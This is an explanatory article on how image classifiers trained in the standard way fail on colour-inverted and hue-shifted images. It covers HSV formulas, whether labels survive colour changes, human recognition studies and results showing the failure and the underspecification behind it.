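# Domain generalisation in image classifiers and robustness to colour inversion and hue shifts

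## Background: domains, standard training and the colour transformations

Domain generalisation is the study of how to train a machine learning model on some kinds of data so that it stays accurate on a kind that was not in its training data. In image classification, where the model names what a picture shows, the usual test is a change of style, such as training on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then testing on sketches. A change of colour is a simpler test. Image-editing software can turn a photograph into its negative or move all its colours round the colour wheel. A person will normally still recognise a horse or a stop sign, but a classifier with excellent accuracy on the original photographs may do badly. Because a short formula describes each of these changes completely, researchers can work out exactly what changed in the picture and what did not, which nobody can do for the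 difference between a photograph and a cartoon.

### Images, classifiers and standard training

A digital colour picture is an array of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the amounts of red, green and blue light. Files usually store them as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The formulas below divide them by 255, so 0 means none of that colour and 1 means the maximum. Black is (0, 0, 0), white is (1, 1, 1), and any three equal numbers make a grey. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a tiny size common in research, has 3,072 numbers.

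A classifier is a function f that takes such an array x and returns a class, such as "horse" or "frog". *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) splits f into two stages, f = w ∘ φ. The featuriser φ turns the pixels into a shorter list of numbers, called features, and w uses them to pick a class. In most of the work on colour, φ is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small grids of weights across the picture and repeats the operation over several layers. Training fits these weights to labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ).

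Fitting a model requires a loss ℓ, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. But neural networks are trained by small adjustments, which requires a loss that responds to small changes. They mostly use the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct class. This loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90 per cent and about 4.6 when it is 1 per cent.

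Ideally one would minimise the population risk, the expected loss over everything that the source of images could produce:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from the distribution P.

Nobody has P, only the n examples. Standard training therefore minimises the average over those:

(1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), with i running from 1 to n.

This is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. If the examples come from several sources, ERM pools them and ignores which came from where.

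If the examples are independent draws from P, then by the law of large numbers the average loss of any function fixed in advance approaches its population risk, the expected loss on new examples from P, as n grows. ERM, however, chooses f after looking at the examples, so the training average is too low for the function it chose. Theory bounds this gap by limiting how rich a family of functions ERM can search, but the argument is weaker for deep networks because they have enough capacity to memorise their whole training set, as *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2017) points out. Practitioners therefore hold back some images from the same source and measure accuracy on those. With 10,000 test images and a true accuracy of 90 per cent, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points, which is very strong evidence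 by the field's standards, but only for images from that source.

The risk formula does not constrain how a classifier behaves on images outside P. Suppose f classifies ordinary photographs well, and g agrees with f on every ordinary photograph but labels every negative "frog". If P never produces negatives, f and g have exactly the same population and empirical risk, and no number of further photographs from P could distinguish them. A high test score therefore does not show whether training has produced something like f or something like g. The outcome depends on the network's design, the optimisation procedure and accidents of the training images.

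### Domains and the shifts between them

*Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines a domain as a joint probability distribution P(X, Y) over inputs and labels. For image classifiers, this means a source of labelled images, such as press photographs, children's drawings or the output of one hospital's scanner. A distribution shift is a difference between the training and test distributions. Since P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X), the shift can be in the images, P(X), in the rule that links images to labels, P(Y | X), or in both. Replacing photographs with sketches changes the images but not the rule. The rule would change if a country decided that blue discs on road signs meant "no entry".

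The shift need not be noticeable to a person. Zhou and colleagues describe an early experiment by Torralba and Efros with two standard image collections, Caltech101 and LabelMe. A classifier trained to recognise people in Caltech101 images reached 99.6 per cent on other images from Caltech101 but 11.8 per cent on LabelMe, although the task was the same.

In domain generalisation, a model is trained on labelled examples from one or more domains and must be accurate on another domain, with no training examples from that domain, labelled or unlabelled. Blanchard and colleagues formalised the problem in 2011. They wanted to classify cells in patients' blood samples automatically, but a classifier trained on past patients did not generalise to new ones, and collecting training data for each new patient was impractical. The standard leave-one-domain-out evaluation trains a model on all but one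 domain in a collection, tests it on the remaining domain, and repeats this for each domain.

Without further assumptions, no method can solve this problem, because the test domain could be anything. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore stress that one must assume some regularity that holds across both the training and test domains, and that methods differ in which regularity they assume and how they estimate it. Much of the later discussion of colour depends on whether the assumed regularity is the relevant one.

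Negatives fit this definition. Applying one fixed transformation T to every picture in a domain and keeping the labels produces pairs (T(x), y) that form a new domain. (Keeping the labels is only valid if the colour change leaves the right answer the same, which is a separate question.) Most experiments on colour then fall under what Zhou and colleagues call the single-source setting, with one training domain. A learner trained on a single set of ordinary photographs can't look for what different domains have in common, as it could if it also had paintings and cartoons.

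Three neighbouring problems are easy to confuse with domain generalisation.

Domain adaptation is the problem closest to domain generalisation. The learner also has unlabelled pictures from the test domain during training, so it can measure how they differ from the labelled ones and correct for the difference. This would make negatives much easier to handle, because a few thousand unlabelled negatives would be enough to show that light and dark had been swapped. Zhou and colleagues argue that pictures from the test domain are often unavailable. They give the example of road scenes, since nobody can photograph every street in every kind of weather beforehand.

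Work on corruption robustness degrades ordinary test images with noise, blur and similar damage. It differs little from single-source domain generalisation, and Zhou and colleagues list several collections of corrupted images among the domain-generalisation datasets. As with corruptions, a program applies colour transformations to existing images. Heavy noise or blur permanently destroys detail, but colour inversion loses nothing, since a second inversion restores the original.

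Adversarial robustness concerns changes chosen to make a particular model fail. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) state the usual version: find the smallest perturbation δ such that F(x + δ) ≠ F(x), where F is the classifier. The result typically looks identical to the original. Colour inversion, by contrast, changes a channel value x by |1 − 2x|, so black and white swap and only mid-grey is unchanged, and an attacker has no parameter to tune. In a hue shift, the angle can be drawn at random or chosen for each image by searching for one that fools the model. The search is adversarial even though the change is large and plainly visible. Hosseini and Poovendran call such images "semantic adversarial examples", which an attacker may alter greatly as long as a person would still see the same object.

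### The negative, the hue shift and the value shift

Hosseini and colleagues define the negative channel by channel. If X is the value of a pixel in one channel, on the scale from 0 to 1, then

X* = 1 − X.

Colour inversion reverses the sign of the difference between two neighbouring pixels without changing its size. Every edge therefore keeps its position and strength, but its light and dark sides swap.

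For the other two transformations the red, green and blue values are awkward, and it helps to describe the same colour by hue, saturation and value (HSV). Let M be the largest of a pixel's three values R, G and B, let m be the smallest, and let C = M − m. The value is V = M. The saturation, or colourfulness, is S = C/M, with S = 0 for black. The hue is an angle on the colour wheel, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°:

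- if red is largest, H = 60° × (G − B)/C, plus 360° if that comes out negative;
- if green is largest, H = 60° × (2 + (B − R)/C);
- if blue is largest, H = 60° × (4 + (R − G)/C).

A grey has C = 0 and no hue.

A hue shift by an angle δ adds δ to the hue of every pixel and leaves the other two components alone:

H* = (H + δ) mod 360°, S* = S, V* = V.

Hosseini and Poovendran use this formula with hue on a scale from 0 to 1, though in their experiments they let the saturation move as well. Software follows the same recipe. PyTorch's *adjust_hue*, a routine from a standard library for neural networks, converts the picture to HSV, shifts the hue channel cyclically by up to half a turn in either direction, and converts back. (There is also a geometric description of hue shifts, as rotations in the space of red, green and blue, which some network designs exploit.)

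A value shift by an amount δ changes only the value, and cuts it off at the ends of the scale:

V* = min(1, max(0, V + δ)), H* = H, S* = S.

This multiplies a pixel's red, green and blue components by the same factor, V*/V. A black pixel has no colour to scale up, so it turns grey. Because of the cut-off, two pixels with values 0.8 and 0.95 both become 1 after a shift of 0.3, and no later step can recover which was brighter. A hue shift, by contrast, can be undone by rotating the hue back by the same amount.

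None of these components is brightness as people perceive it. A common stand-in is the weighted average that programs use to convert a colour picture to greyscale. OpenCV's *Color conversions*, part of the manual of a widely used vision library, gives it as

Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B.

Green counts for most and blue for least, roughly in line with the sensitivity of the human eye.

The pixel (0.9, 0.5, 0.3), a light orange, shows how the transformations differ. Red is the largest channel, so M = 0.9, m = 0.3 and C = 0.6, and the hue is 60° × (0.5 − 0.3)/0.6 = 20°. The negative is (0.1, 0.5, 0.7). Blue is now the largest channel, C is still 0.6, and the hue is 60° × (4 + (0.1 − 0.5)/0.6) = 200°. The value falls from 0.9 to 0.7.

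| Pixel | Red, green, blue | Hue | Saturation | Value | Greyscale brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.9, 0.5, 0.3) | 20° | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Negative | (0.1, 0.5, 0.7) | 200° | 0.86 | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| Hue shift by 180° | (0.3, 0.7, 0.9) | 200° | 0.67 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Value shift by −0.3 | (0.6, 0.33, 0.2) | 20° | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.40 |

The negative turns the hue of every pixel that has one by exactly 180°, because subtracting all three channels from 1 reverses their order and keeps their spacing. It also reverses greyscale brightness, because the three weights add up to 1 and Y therefore becomes 1 − Y, here from 0.60 to 0.40. The HSV value becomes 1 − m, where m is the smallest channel of the original, which is why it went to 0.7 rather than to one minus its original value, 0.1.

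The darkened pixel in the last row happens to have the same greyscale brightness as the negative. A value shift and a negative can look alike on a single pixel, but they differ across a whole picture. The value shift keeps the pixels in the same order of value, apart from ties at the cut-off, while the negative makes light parts dark and dark parts light.

A hue shift by half a turn is the transformation that people most often mistake for a negative. R Documentation's *Adjust the hue of an image* describes its result as an image with complementary colours, which is also how many people would describe a negative. The half-turn replaces each red, green and blue value x by M + m − x, where M and m are the pixel's largest and smallest channel values, while the negative replaces x by 1 − x. The two agree only on pixels where M + m = 1. Fully saturated colours at full value meet this condition,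 so both transformations turn pure red into cyan. The half-turn leaves white, black and all greys unchanged, so it has no effect on a black-and-white picture, while the negative swaps white and black.

Converting pictures to greyscale does not fully protect a classifier from hue shifts, because a hue shift in HSV can change a pixel's greyscale brightness. Hosseini and Poovendran describe HSV as separating colour from the structure of the object, which they equate with brightness, but by brightness they mean V, the largest of the three RGB channels. Yellow (1, 1, 0) and blue (0, 0, 1) have hues of 60° and 240°, so a 180° hue shift turns each into the other. Both have V = 1, but their greyscale brightness by the OpenCV weights is 0.886 for yellow and 0.114 for blue.

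In greyscale, a yellow shape on a mid-grey background of brightness 0.5 appears as a light shape on a darker background. Shifting the hue by 180° leaves the background at 0.5 but lowers the shape's brightness to 0.114, which turns the greyscale picture into its own negative. A 60° shift that turns the yellow into pure green has a smaller effect: the shape's brightness is then 0.587, still slightly lighter than the background. Conversion to greyscale therefore weakens the effect of a hue shift but does not remove it, and the remaining effect depends on the colours in the picture and the angle of the shift.

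If the classifier received only V instead of the weighted average, a hue shift would not affect its input, because V does not change. But red, yellow, blue and white all have V = 1 at full strength, so the red rim of a traffic sign would be indistinguishable from its white centre. In colour spaces based on human perception, such as CIELAB, one can shift the hue and keep the perceived lightness nearly fixed, but experiments on classifiers mostly use HSV.

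### The datasets that recur

MNIST is a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes. Hosseini and colleagues divide it into 50,000 images for training, 10,000 for validation (choosing settings during development) and 10,000 for testing. Hue shifts do not affect the images because they are greyscale. The digits are light on a black background, so the negative resembles ink on paper.

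CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Its ten classes are airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Most of the hue measurements use this dataset.

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has 39,209 training and 12,630 test photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign. Some kinds appear much more often than others. Hosseini and colleagues also made a greyscale version, which makes it possible to test the effect of inversion on the same signs without hue.

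PACS is the only dataset here designed for domain generalisation. Its 9,991 images come from four domains (photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch), and researchers usually train on three and test on the fourth. None of the domains consists of colour-inverted or hue-shifted images.

Standard training on PACS also involves random changes to the images, which the formula for ERM does not show. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained every method in their comparison, including ERM, on randomly altered images for all datasets except those derived from MNIST. They cropped and mirrored images at random, made small random changes to colour, and converted images to greyscale with a probability of 10 per cent. Their ERM models were therefore trained on some variation in colour, but not on inverted images.

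## When a colour change leaves the correct label unchanged

Every accuracy figure for negatives or hue-shifted images depends on the assumption that the original label still applies, which is safer for some tasks than for others. Hardly anyone would dispute that the negative of a horse photo still shows a horse, so a classifier that answers "frog" has made a mistake. But a hue shift of 120° turns a ripe red tomato green, and a classifier that then answers "unripe" is arguably right.

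### Label preservation depends on the classes

Let Y be the set of classes and c(x) the class in Y that is correct for the image x. A transformation T preserves labels on a domain if

c(T(x)) = c(x)

for every image x that the domain produces, or in practice for nearly every one. Whether this holds depends on the images and on Y as well as on T.

Whether a colour change leaves the correct label unchanged depends partly on the set of classes. ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes in its standard version, including more than a hundred dog breeds. Three of these breeds are setters with similar outlines but different colours: the Irish setter is deep red, the Gordon setter is black and tan, and the English setter is white with darker flecks. Inverting the colours of an Irish setter produces a pale blue dog, which people can still recognise as a dog, but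 few could name the breed. Hosseini and colleagues argue that inversion leaves the correct class unchanged in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, where the classes are very distinct, but may not in datasets with many closely related classes, such as ImageNet.

The correct label for the same photographs can survive a colour change if the classes are coarser. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) merged part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair, because people asked to name an object say "dog" rather than "German shepherd". Under those categories, the correct label for the blue setter is still "dog".

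Whether the label stays correct can also depend on the size of the change. A value shift of 0.3 turns the black background of an MNIST digit dark grey and leaves the white strokes white, so the digit stays legible. A value shift of 1 turns the whole image white, so the digit disappears. Inversion and hue shifts are reversible, so they cannot destroy information about the class, but they can change which class the image appears to show.

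### Who decides what a picture shows

If the correct label depends only on the object photographed, every transformation of the image preserves it. A photo of a ripe tomato would keep the label "ripe" even after editing turned it into a blank square, because editing the image doesn't change the tomato. This definition is therefore no help in deciding which colour changes preserve the label.

Hosseini and Poovendran go by human perception instead. Writing Ω for the human visual system and F for the classifier, they look for an altered image x* such that

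Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x).

A person gives the original and recoloured images the same label, but the classifier does not. Here, "semantic" means that people judge the correct label to be unchanged.

The formula treats human vision as a function with a single output, but people disagree, and someone who is colour-blind may disagree with most others about a tomato. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for testing how people see such images, uses a version that allows for disagreement. It defines P_H(y | x) as the distribution of labels that human annotators give to x, and requires only that the most common label stay the same after the change. This requirement is lenient, because a label can count as preserved even when most people get it wrong. That would happen if 95 people in 100 saw a cat in the original but only 30 saw one in the altered version,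 with the other 70 split evenly among ten other animals.

To generate images, Hosseini and Poovendran replaced the condition Ω(x*) = Ω(x) with one that a computer can check, which is that each pixel's value component in HSV stays the same. They expected this substitute to work because of shape bias. They did not test their original criterion with human observers, but pointed to sample images in which the object is still recognisable.

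### Shape bias

Shape bias is a tendency to classify objects by shape rather than by colour or texture. The idea comes from research on how children learn words, and Hosseini and Poovendran cite *The importance of shape in early lexical learning* (1988) by Landau, Smith and Jones. In experiments of this kind, a child sees an unfamiliar object, hears a made-up name for it, and decides which of several other objects the name also fits. Some of these share the first object's shape, and others its size or texture. Children tend to extend the name to objects of the same shape. This is usually the right guess when learning nouns, because a tin cup and a china cup have much the same shape.

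Hosseini and Poovendran infer from this that a classifier should also recognise objects in changed colours. The inference is reasonable for cups and horses, but the bias does not support it in general. The bias describes how people extend a new name when they have little other information. Colour can still matter for distinctions they learn later, as it does when they sort laundry or pick fruit.

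Naming an object by its shape does not require discarding its colour. In *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues (2023) argue from earlier research that human vision keeps colour information while it forms abstractions. They also compared the colour similarities people reported in an online survey with those implied by networks' internal features. The networks predicted people's judgements poorly, both for plain blocks of colour and for CIFAR-10 photographs. This work suggests that a network that ignored colour altogether would be a poor model of human vision even if it named a blue horse correctly, though it does not establish how people recognise one.

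A network can be biased towards shape over colour and also towards texture over shape. Hosseini and Poovendran cite work by Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), which compared shape with colour and found that networks trained on ImageNet have a shape bias of their own. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, by Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), compared shape with texture, so the two results are compatible.

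### Traffic signs in negative

The most direct evidence that people can classify negatives comes from a small test by Hosseini and colleagues. Ten people looked at colour and greyscale pictures from the GTSRB test set, with some of each kind shown as negatives. They had to match each picture to a sign class, using reference pictures of the classes. They did not know that the samples included negatives.

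People correctly classified 98.48 per cent of colour pictures of signs and 97.31 per cent of colour negatives. In greyscale, they correctly classified 98.00 per cent of the originals and 96.41 per cent of the negatives. These losses of 1.2 and 1.6 percentage points are small, although the error rate on colour signs rose by about three quarters, from 1.52 to 2.69 per cent. Hosseini and colleagues do not report how many pictures each person classified, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to chance. Only a very large error could close the gap between people and the researchers' networks, which were trained on the same signs and did far worse on negatives.

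Choosing from a fixed set of classes made the task easier. Hosseini and colleagues point out that the task was to decide which class an image belongs to, not what it represents. They give the example of a plain diamond, an upside-down triangle and an octagon. None of these is a real sign, but a person with the reference pictures can still assign each one to a class because only one sign in the set has that shape. In their account, people realise that the colour information is gone and look for whatever feature best singles out one class.

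This design is a fair test of label preservation, since a classifier also chooses from a fixed list, and the result shows that the negative retains enough information to identify the right sign. The result is weaker evidence about how people generalise, because they could compare every picture with the references and presumably had years of experience with road signs. Converting the images to greyscale lowered people's accuracy by only half a percentage point, which shows that these classes depend little on colour.

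### Faces and objects in negative

Faces are the best-known example of images that people struggle to recognise in negative. Hosseini and Poovendran accept that negatives are harder for people to recognise than colour-shifted images, citing R. J. Phillips's 1972 paper *Why are faces hard to recognize in photographic negative?* Inversion leaves every edge in place, and a viewer can still tell that the picture shows a face, but often not whose it is, even if the person is famous.

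Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why faces are hard to recognise in photographic negatives. One is that shadows become bright, so the viewer misjudges the shape of the face. Another is that inversion reverses the contrast in pigmentation, such as dark eyebrows on paler skin. A third is that people rely on the usual order of light and dark around the eyes, which inversion also reverses.

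Studies disagree on whether the difficulty extends beyond faces. In one experiment, observers became expert at telling apart smooth, pigmented blobs that resembled one another about as closely as a set of faces. When the sample and the pictures to be matched had opposite contrast, faces became markedly harder to match, but blobs did not. In *The role of surface pigmentation for recognition revealed by contrast reversal*, however, Vuong, Peissig and colleagues (2005) found that reversal disrupted recognition of both faces and Greebles, a family of invented three-dimensional figures, and more so when the surfaces were pigmented. Much the same group had already presented a conference poster titled *Recognition of familiar objects is impaired by contrast reversal* (Peissig, Vuong and colleagues, 2003).

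The face, blob and Greeble experiments tested whether people could tell similar individuals apart, such as one face from another. This task is closer to distinguishing breeds of setter than to distinguishing a horse from a ship. The experiments therefore give little reason to doubt that people can sort negatives into the ten CIFAR-10 classes, though they suggest that negatives would be harder than the original images to sort into finer classes.

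Hosseini and Poovendran's human criterion is also limited because it depends on what people can recognise, which can be less than the information in the image. If a viewer no longer recognises a face after colour inversion, the identity label is not preserved under this criterion, even though a program could undo the inversion and identify the person as well as before.

### False colours and visible tampering

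Geirhos and colleagues compared people and networks in a test that changes colour without changing light and dark. They converted photographs to a colour space modelled on the eye's colour channels, with one axis for luminance (physical brightness weighted by the eye's sensitivity) and two for colour. They then reversed the sign of both colour axes and left luminance alone. The result has roughly the opposite colours of the original, like a negative, but light parts stay light. A 180° hue shift in HSV, by contrast, can change luminance a great deal.

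Six observers each completed 1,120 trials, half with true colours and half with reversed colours. A picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, a noise pattern replaced it for another 200, and the observer then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories. Three networks trained on ImageNet (VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152) classified the same kinds of picture. People and networks performed similarly on the images with reversed colours, but people were more robust to ten of the other manipulations, including blur, noise and rotation.

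People could still recognise broad categories such as "dog" and "chair" at a glance when the colours were reversed. The finding that networks matched people is less certain, because the photographs came from ImageNet's training set. The networks had probably learned from unaltered versions of the test pictures, an advantage the human observers did not have. The experiment also did not swap light and dark, so it does not show whether the labels stay recognisable in photographic negatives.

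The SCOOTER study of 2025 was much larger, but it instead tested whether people could tell altered images from real photographs. Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks on a total of 346 people. One attack, by Hosseini and Poovendran, shifts hue and saturation until the classifier makes a mistake. For this attack, 74 people passed the checks, which included a test for colour-blindness. Each rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 altered ones on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The real photographs averaged 0.921 and the altered ones −1.063. This gap of 1.984 was almost ten times 0.2, the largest gap that Fazlija and colleagues had decided to treat as practically no difference.

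This counts against Hosseini and Poovendran's claim that their images look natural. The instructions had told participants to rate unnatural colouring as a modification, so they were looking for it, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. The result does not test whether the label is preserved, since a person can be certain that a picture of a lizard has been altered and still be certain that it shows a lizard. Fazlija and colleagues distinguish whether people assign the same class from whether they notice a change, and their participants judged only the second.

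### Classes that colour helps to define

Suppose a classifier is fully invariant to hue, so that it gives the same answer to a picture and to all its hue-shifted versions. Call that whole family of pictures the orbit of x. The best such a classifier can do is to give each orbit its most common class, so its accuracy on unaltered pictures cannot exceed

E[max over y of P(y | orbit of x)],

where the expectation runs over the pictures in the domain. If all the pictures in an orbit share one label, the ceiling is 100 per cent and invariance costs nothing.

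A hue shift can change the correct label when the task is to judge whether fruit is ripe. Suppose for simplicity that an unripe tomato looks exactly like a ripe one with its hue shifted, and that a dataset contains close-ups of single tomatoes on a white background, 80 per cent of them ripe. Each orbit, meaning the set of images that hue shifts can turn into one another, then contains both ripe and unripe tomatoes. A classifier that gives the same answer for every image in an orbit can be right at most 80 per cent of the time, which a program could match by always answering "ripe". A classifier that used only hue would get every picture right.

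The result changes if the tomatoes are still on the plant. A ripe tomato is red, about 120° from the green leaves on the colour wheel, while an unripe one is close to the leaves in hue. A hue shift moves fruit and leaves together and keeps the difference between them, so even a fully invariant classifier can use it. Invariance removes absolute hue, which is a serious loss only when nothing else in the picture serves as a reference. The human criterion doesn't settle the correct label here, because one person shown a green tomato among blue leaves may answer "unripe", while another may work out that the picture has been altered and answer "ripe".

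How much hue helps to identify a flower depends on the species. Garden tulips come in so many colours that hue is a poor guide to whether a flower is a tulip. Red campion and white campion look much alike, except that one has pink petals and the other white. A hue shift leaves saturation unchanged, so it cannot turn pink into white, and a classifier that is invariant to hue can still tell the two apart. The yellow flag iris and the blue flag iris, however, differ mainly in hue, and a shift of about half a turn around the colour wheel gives one the colour of the other. Such pairs make flower photographs a useful test for networks with built-in colour symmetry.

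Laboratories stain tissue so that its colours carry information. One common method stains cells that contain a particular protein brown and the remaining nuclei blue. A hue shift that turned brown into blue would make a positive result look negative. But the exact shades vary between laboratories and scanners, so a useful classifier should tolerate small hue shifts within the range that real stains cover.

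A colour change preserves the correct label for some road signs but not others. The GTSRB classes can still be told apart without colour because shape and symbol convey the same information. British direction signs depend more on colour. Their panels are often the same shape, but the background is blue on motorways, green on other main routes and white on minor roads. A hue shift from blue to green leaves the place names readable but changes the kind of road the sign appears to indicate.

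Full colour invariance is therefore a suitable aim when the classes are broad kinds of object, or symbols that can be told apart by shape alone. Digits, the ten CIFAR-10 classes and the GTSRB signs all qualify, so low accuracy on their negatives is a failure. For dog breeds, irises and stained cells, a classifier should keep the colour information and tolerate only colour changes that leave the label correct. Recognising faces in negative is also a legitimate aim, but a classifier that managed it would outperform people.

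## Why standard training fails on negative images

People match negative traffic signs to the right class almost as well as ordinary ones, so a classifier that fails on negatives is missing information they still contain. In 2017 Hosseini and colleagues measured this failure in small CNNs by training each network in the standard way on ordinary images, then testing it on ordinary test images and their negatives. They used LeNet-5, an early digit-reading network, for MNIST and cut-down versions of VGG, a standard design that stacks many small filters, for the other datasets.

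| Training images | Layers in the network | Accuracy on regular images | Accuracy on negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 | 99.21% | 34.65% |
| MNIST with shifted and mirrored copies | 5 | 99.25% | 12.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 78.24% | 38.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 80.86% | 41.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 82.78% | 45.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 83.17% | 46.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 84.01% | 47.88% |
| GTSRB, colour | 8 | 98.54% | 12.66% |
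| GTSRB, greyscale | 8 | 98.12% | 12.29% |

Random guessing would score about 10 per cent on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and Hosseini and colleagues put it at 3.76 per cent on GTSRB. Most of the networks therefore still classified negatives better than chance, but on traffic signs they lost nearly all of their very high accuracy. Accuracy was just as low on greyscale signs, where inversion only swaps light and dark, so the loss of familiar hues cannot be the main cause.

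Negatives are not inherently harder for a network to classify than regular images. When Hosseini and colleagues trained networks from scratch on negatives alone, accuracy on negatives rose with the number of training images, while accuracy on regular images stayed low. Each network does well on images with the polarity it was trained on, where polarity means which parts of an image are light and which are dark.

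Increasing the network from five layers to nine raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.8 percentage points on regular images and 9.3 on negatives. Hosseini and colleagues take this as a sign that deeper networks capture the important features better. But the nine-layer network was still 36 points less accurate on negatives than on regular images, so adding this many layers solves only a small part of the problem.

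### Variety of colour within a class

Hosseini and colleagues explain the differences between datasets by how much colour varies within a class. CIFAR-10 has birds of many colours, so a network that relied on one colour for "bird" would often be wrong in training. Pictures of any one traffic sign are much more alike. As this explanation predicts, the same eight-layer design scored 46.16 per cent on CIFAR-10 negatives and only 12.66 per cent on GTSRB negatives. But the raw scores exaggerate the difference, because GTSRB has 43 classes and CIFAR-10 has 10. Relative to chance, the scores are much closer, at 4.6 times for CIFAR-10 and 3.4 times for GTSRB.

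*AutoAugment* (2018) provides some independent support. Its method automatically searches for the changes to training images that most improve accuracy on a given dataset. Inversion was among the changes it picked most often for photographs of house numbers, but it almost never picked inversion for CIFAR-10. The paper's explanation is that a number's colour matters less than its contrast with the background. House numbers come both light on dark and dark on light, so a network that tolerates inversion is more accurate on ordinary house numbers. Tolerating inversion improves accuracy little on CIFAR-10, so little in standard training encourages it there.

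Adding shifted and mirrored copies to the training set produced the oddest result in the table. Accuracy on regular digits stayed the same, but accuracy on negatives fell from 34.65 to 12.38 per cent, and several repetitions gave similar results. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the extra copies made the network overfit to the training distribution in a "semantic" sense. The copies could not be relied on to help, because they all show light strokes on a dark background, and training on them does not penalise a network for misclassifying negatives. The original 34.65 per cent was a by-product of training, so a change unrelated to polarity could lower it. Why accuracy fell so far, rather than changing slightly, remains unexplained.

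### Equal test accuracy, opposite behaviour

In a follow-up paper, *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018) trained the same architecture, a small VGG with six convolutional layers, on three training sets. The first contained only regular images. The second added their negatives with the correct labels. The third added the negatives with their labels shifted up by one, so a negative 3 was labelled 4 and a negative 9 was labelled 0.

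| Training set | MNIST, regular | MNIST, negative | CIFAR-10, regular | CIFAR-10, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular images only | 99.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 38.7% |
| Regular images and correctly labelled negatives | 99.5% | 99.5% | 78.3% | 78.5% |
| Regular images and relabelled negatives | 99.5% | 0% | 75.4% | 4.2% |

Scoring 0 per cent on negatives requires information about the digits, since random guessing would get about a tenth of them right. The network trained on relabelled negatives gave the shifted label to 99.5 per cent of the negative test digits, so it could recognise both the digit and its polarity and use them together to choose a label.

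Classifiers that perform equally well on regular images can, in theory, behave in opposite ways on their negatives, and these three MNIST networks do so in practice.

The three networks had different training data, so the experiment shows only that such networks exist, not that standard training on one dataset would produce such different results. Another experiment by Hosseini and colleagues comes close to testing this. They first trained two networks on regular and negative images from notMNIST, a collection of the letters A to J in many typefaces. One network had correct labels for the negative letters and the other had shifted labels. They then trained both networks further on only the same regular MNIST digits. On negative digits, the network first trained with correct labels reached 95.4 per cent accuracy, while the other reached about 30 per cent. Since the final training data were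 identical, the difference came from the starting weights.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's score on ordinary images poorly predicted its score on altered ones. For a change of brightness the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. The seed thus matters a good deal for some changes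 and little for others, but the study did not test negatives. The differences between seeds are far smaller than the gap between 30 and 95 per cent, which came from using different starting weights learned from other images.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the most accurate model for the training domain has to use a misleading feature. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. A model that ignored the ink would have done worse on the training hospital's own pictures. MNIST negatives are a case of underspecification, because the network that handles both polarities is just as accurate on regular digits, yet standard training did not select that behaviour. Standard training did not select it on CIFAR-10 either, though there is a slight conflict there, because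 handling both polarities lowers accuracy on regular images by 1.4 points.

### What inversion does to a filter

The cause is visible in the first layer of a CNN. A filter there multiplies the values p₁, …, pₙ in a small patch of the picture by weights w₁, …, wₙ and adds them up:

r = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ.

(There is usually a constant as well, which is left out here.) In the negative, each pᵢ becomes 1 − pᵢ, so the response becomes

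r* = Σᵢ wᵢ (1 − pᵢ) = Σᵢ wᵢ − r.

An edge detector compares one side of a patch with the other, so its weights typically sum to roughly zero. If they sum to exactly zero, inverting the image flips the sign of the filter's response (r* = −r). For example, the filter (−1, +1) applied to neighbouring pixels with values 0.2 and 0.9 gives −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7. In the negative, the pixel values are 0.8 and 0.1, and the filter gives −0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7.

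The next step in most CNNs is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0. The later layers therefore receive 0.7 from this filter on the original and 0 on the negative, even though the edge is still there.

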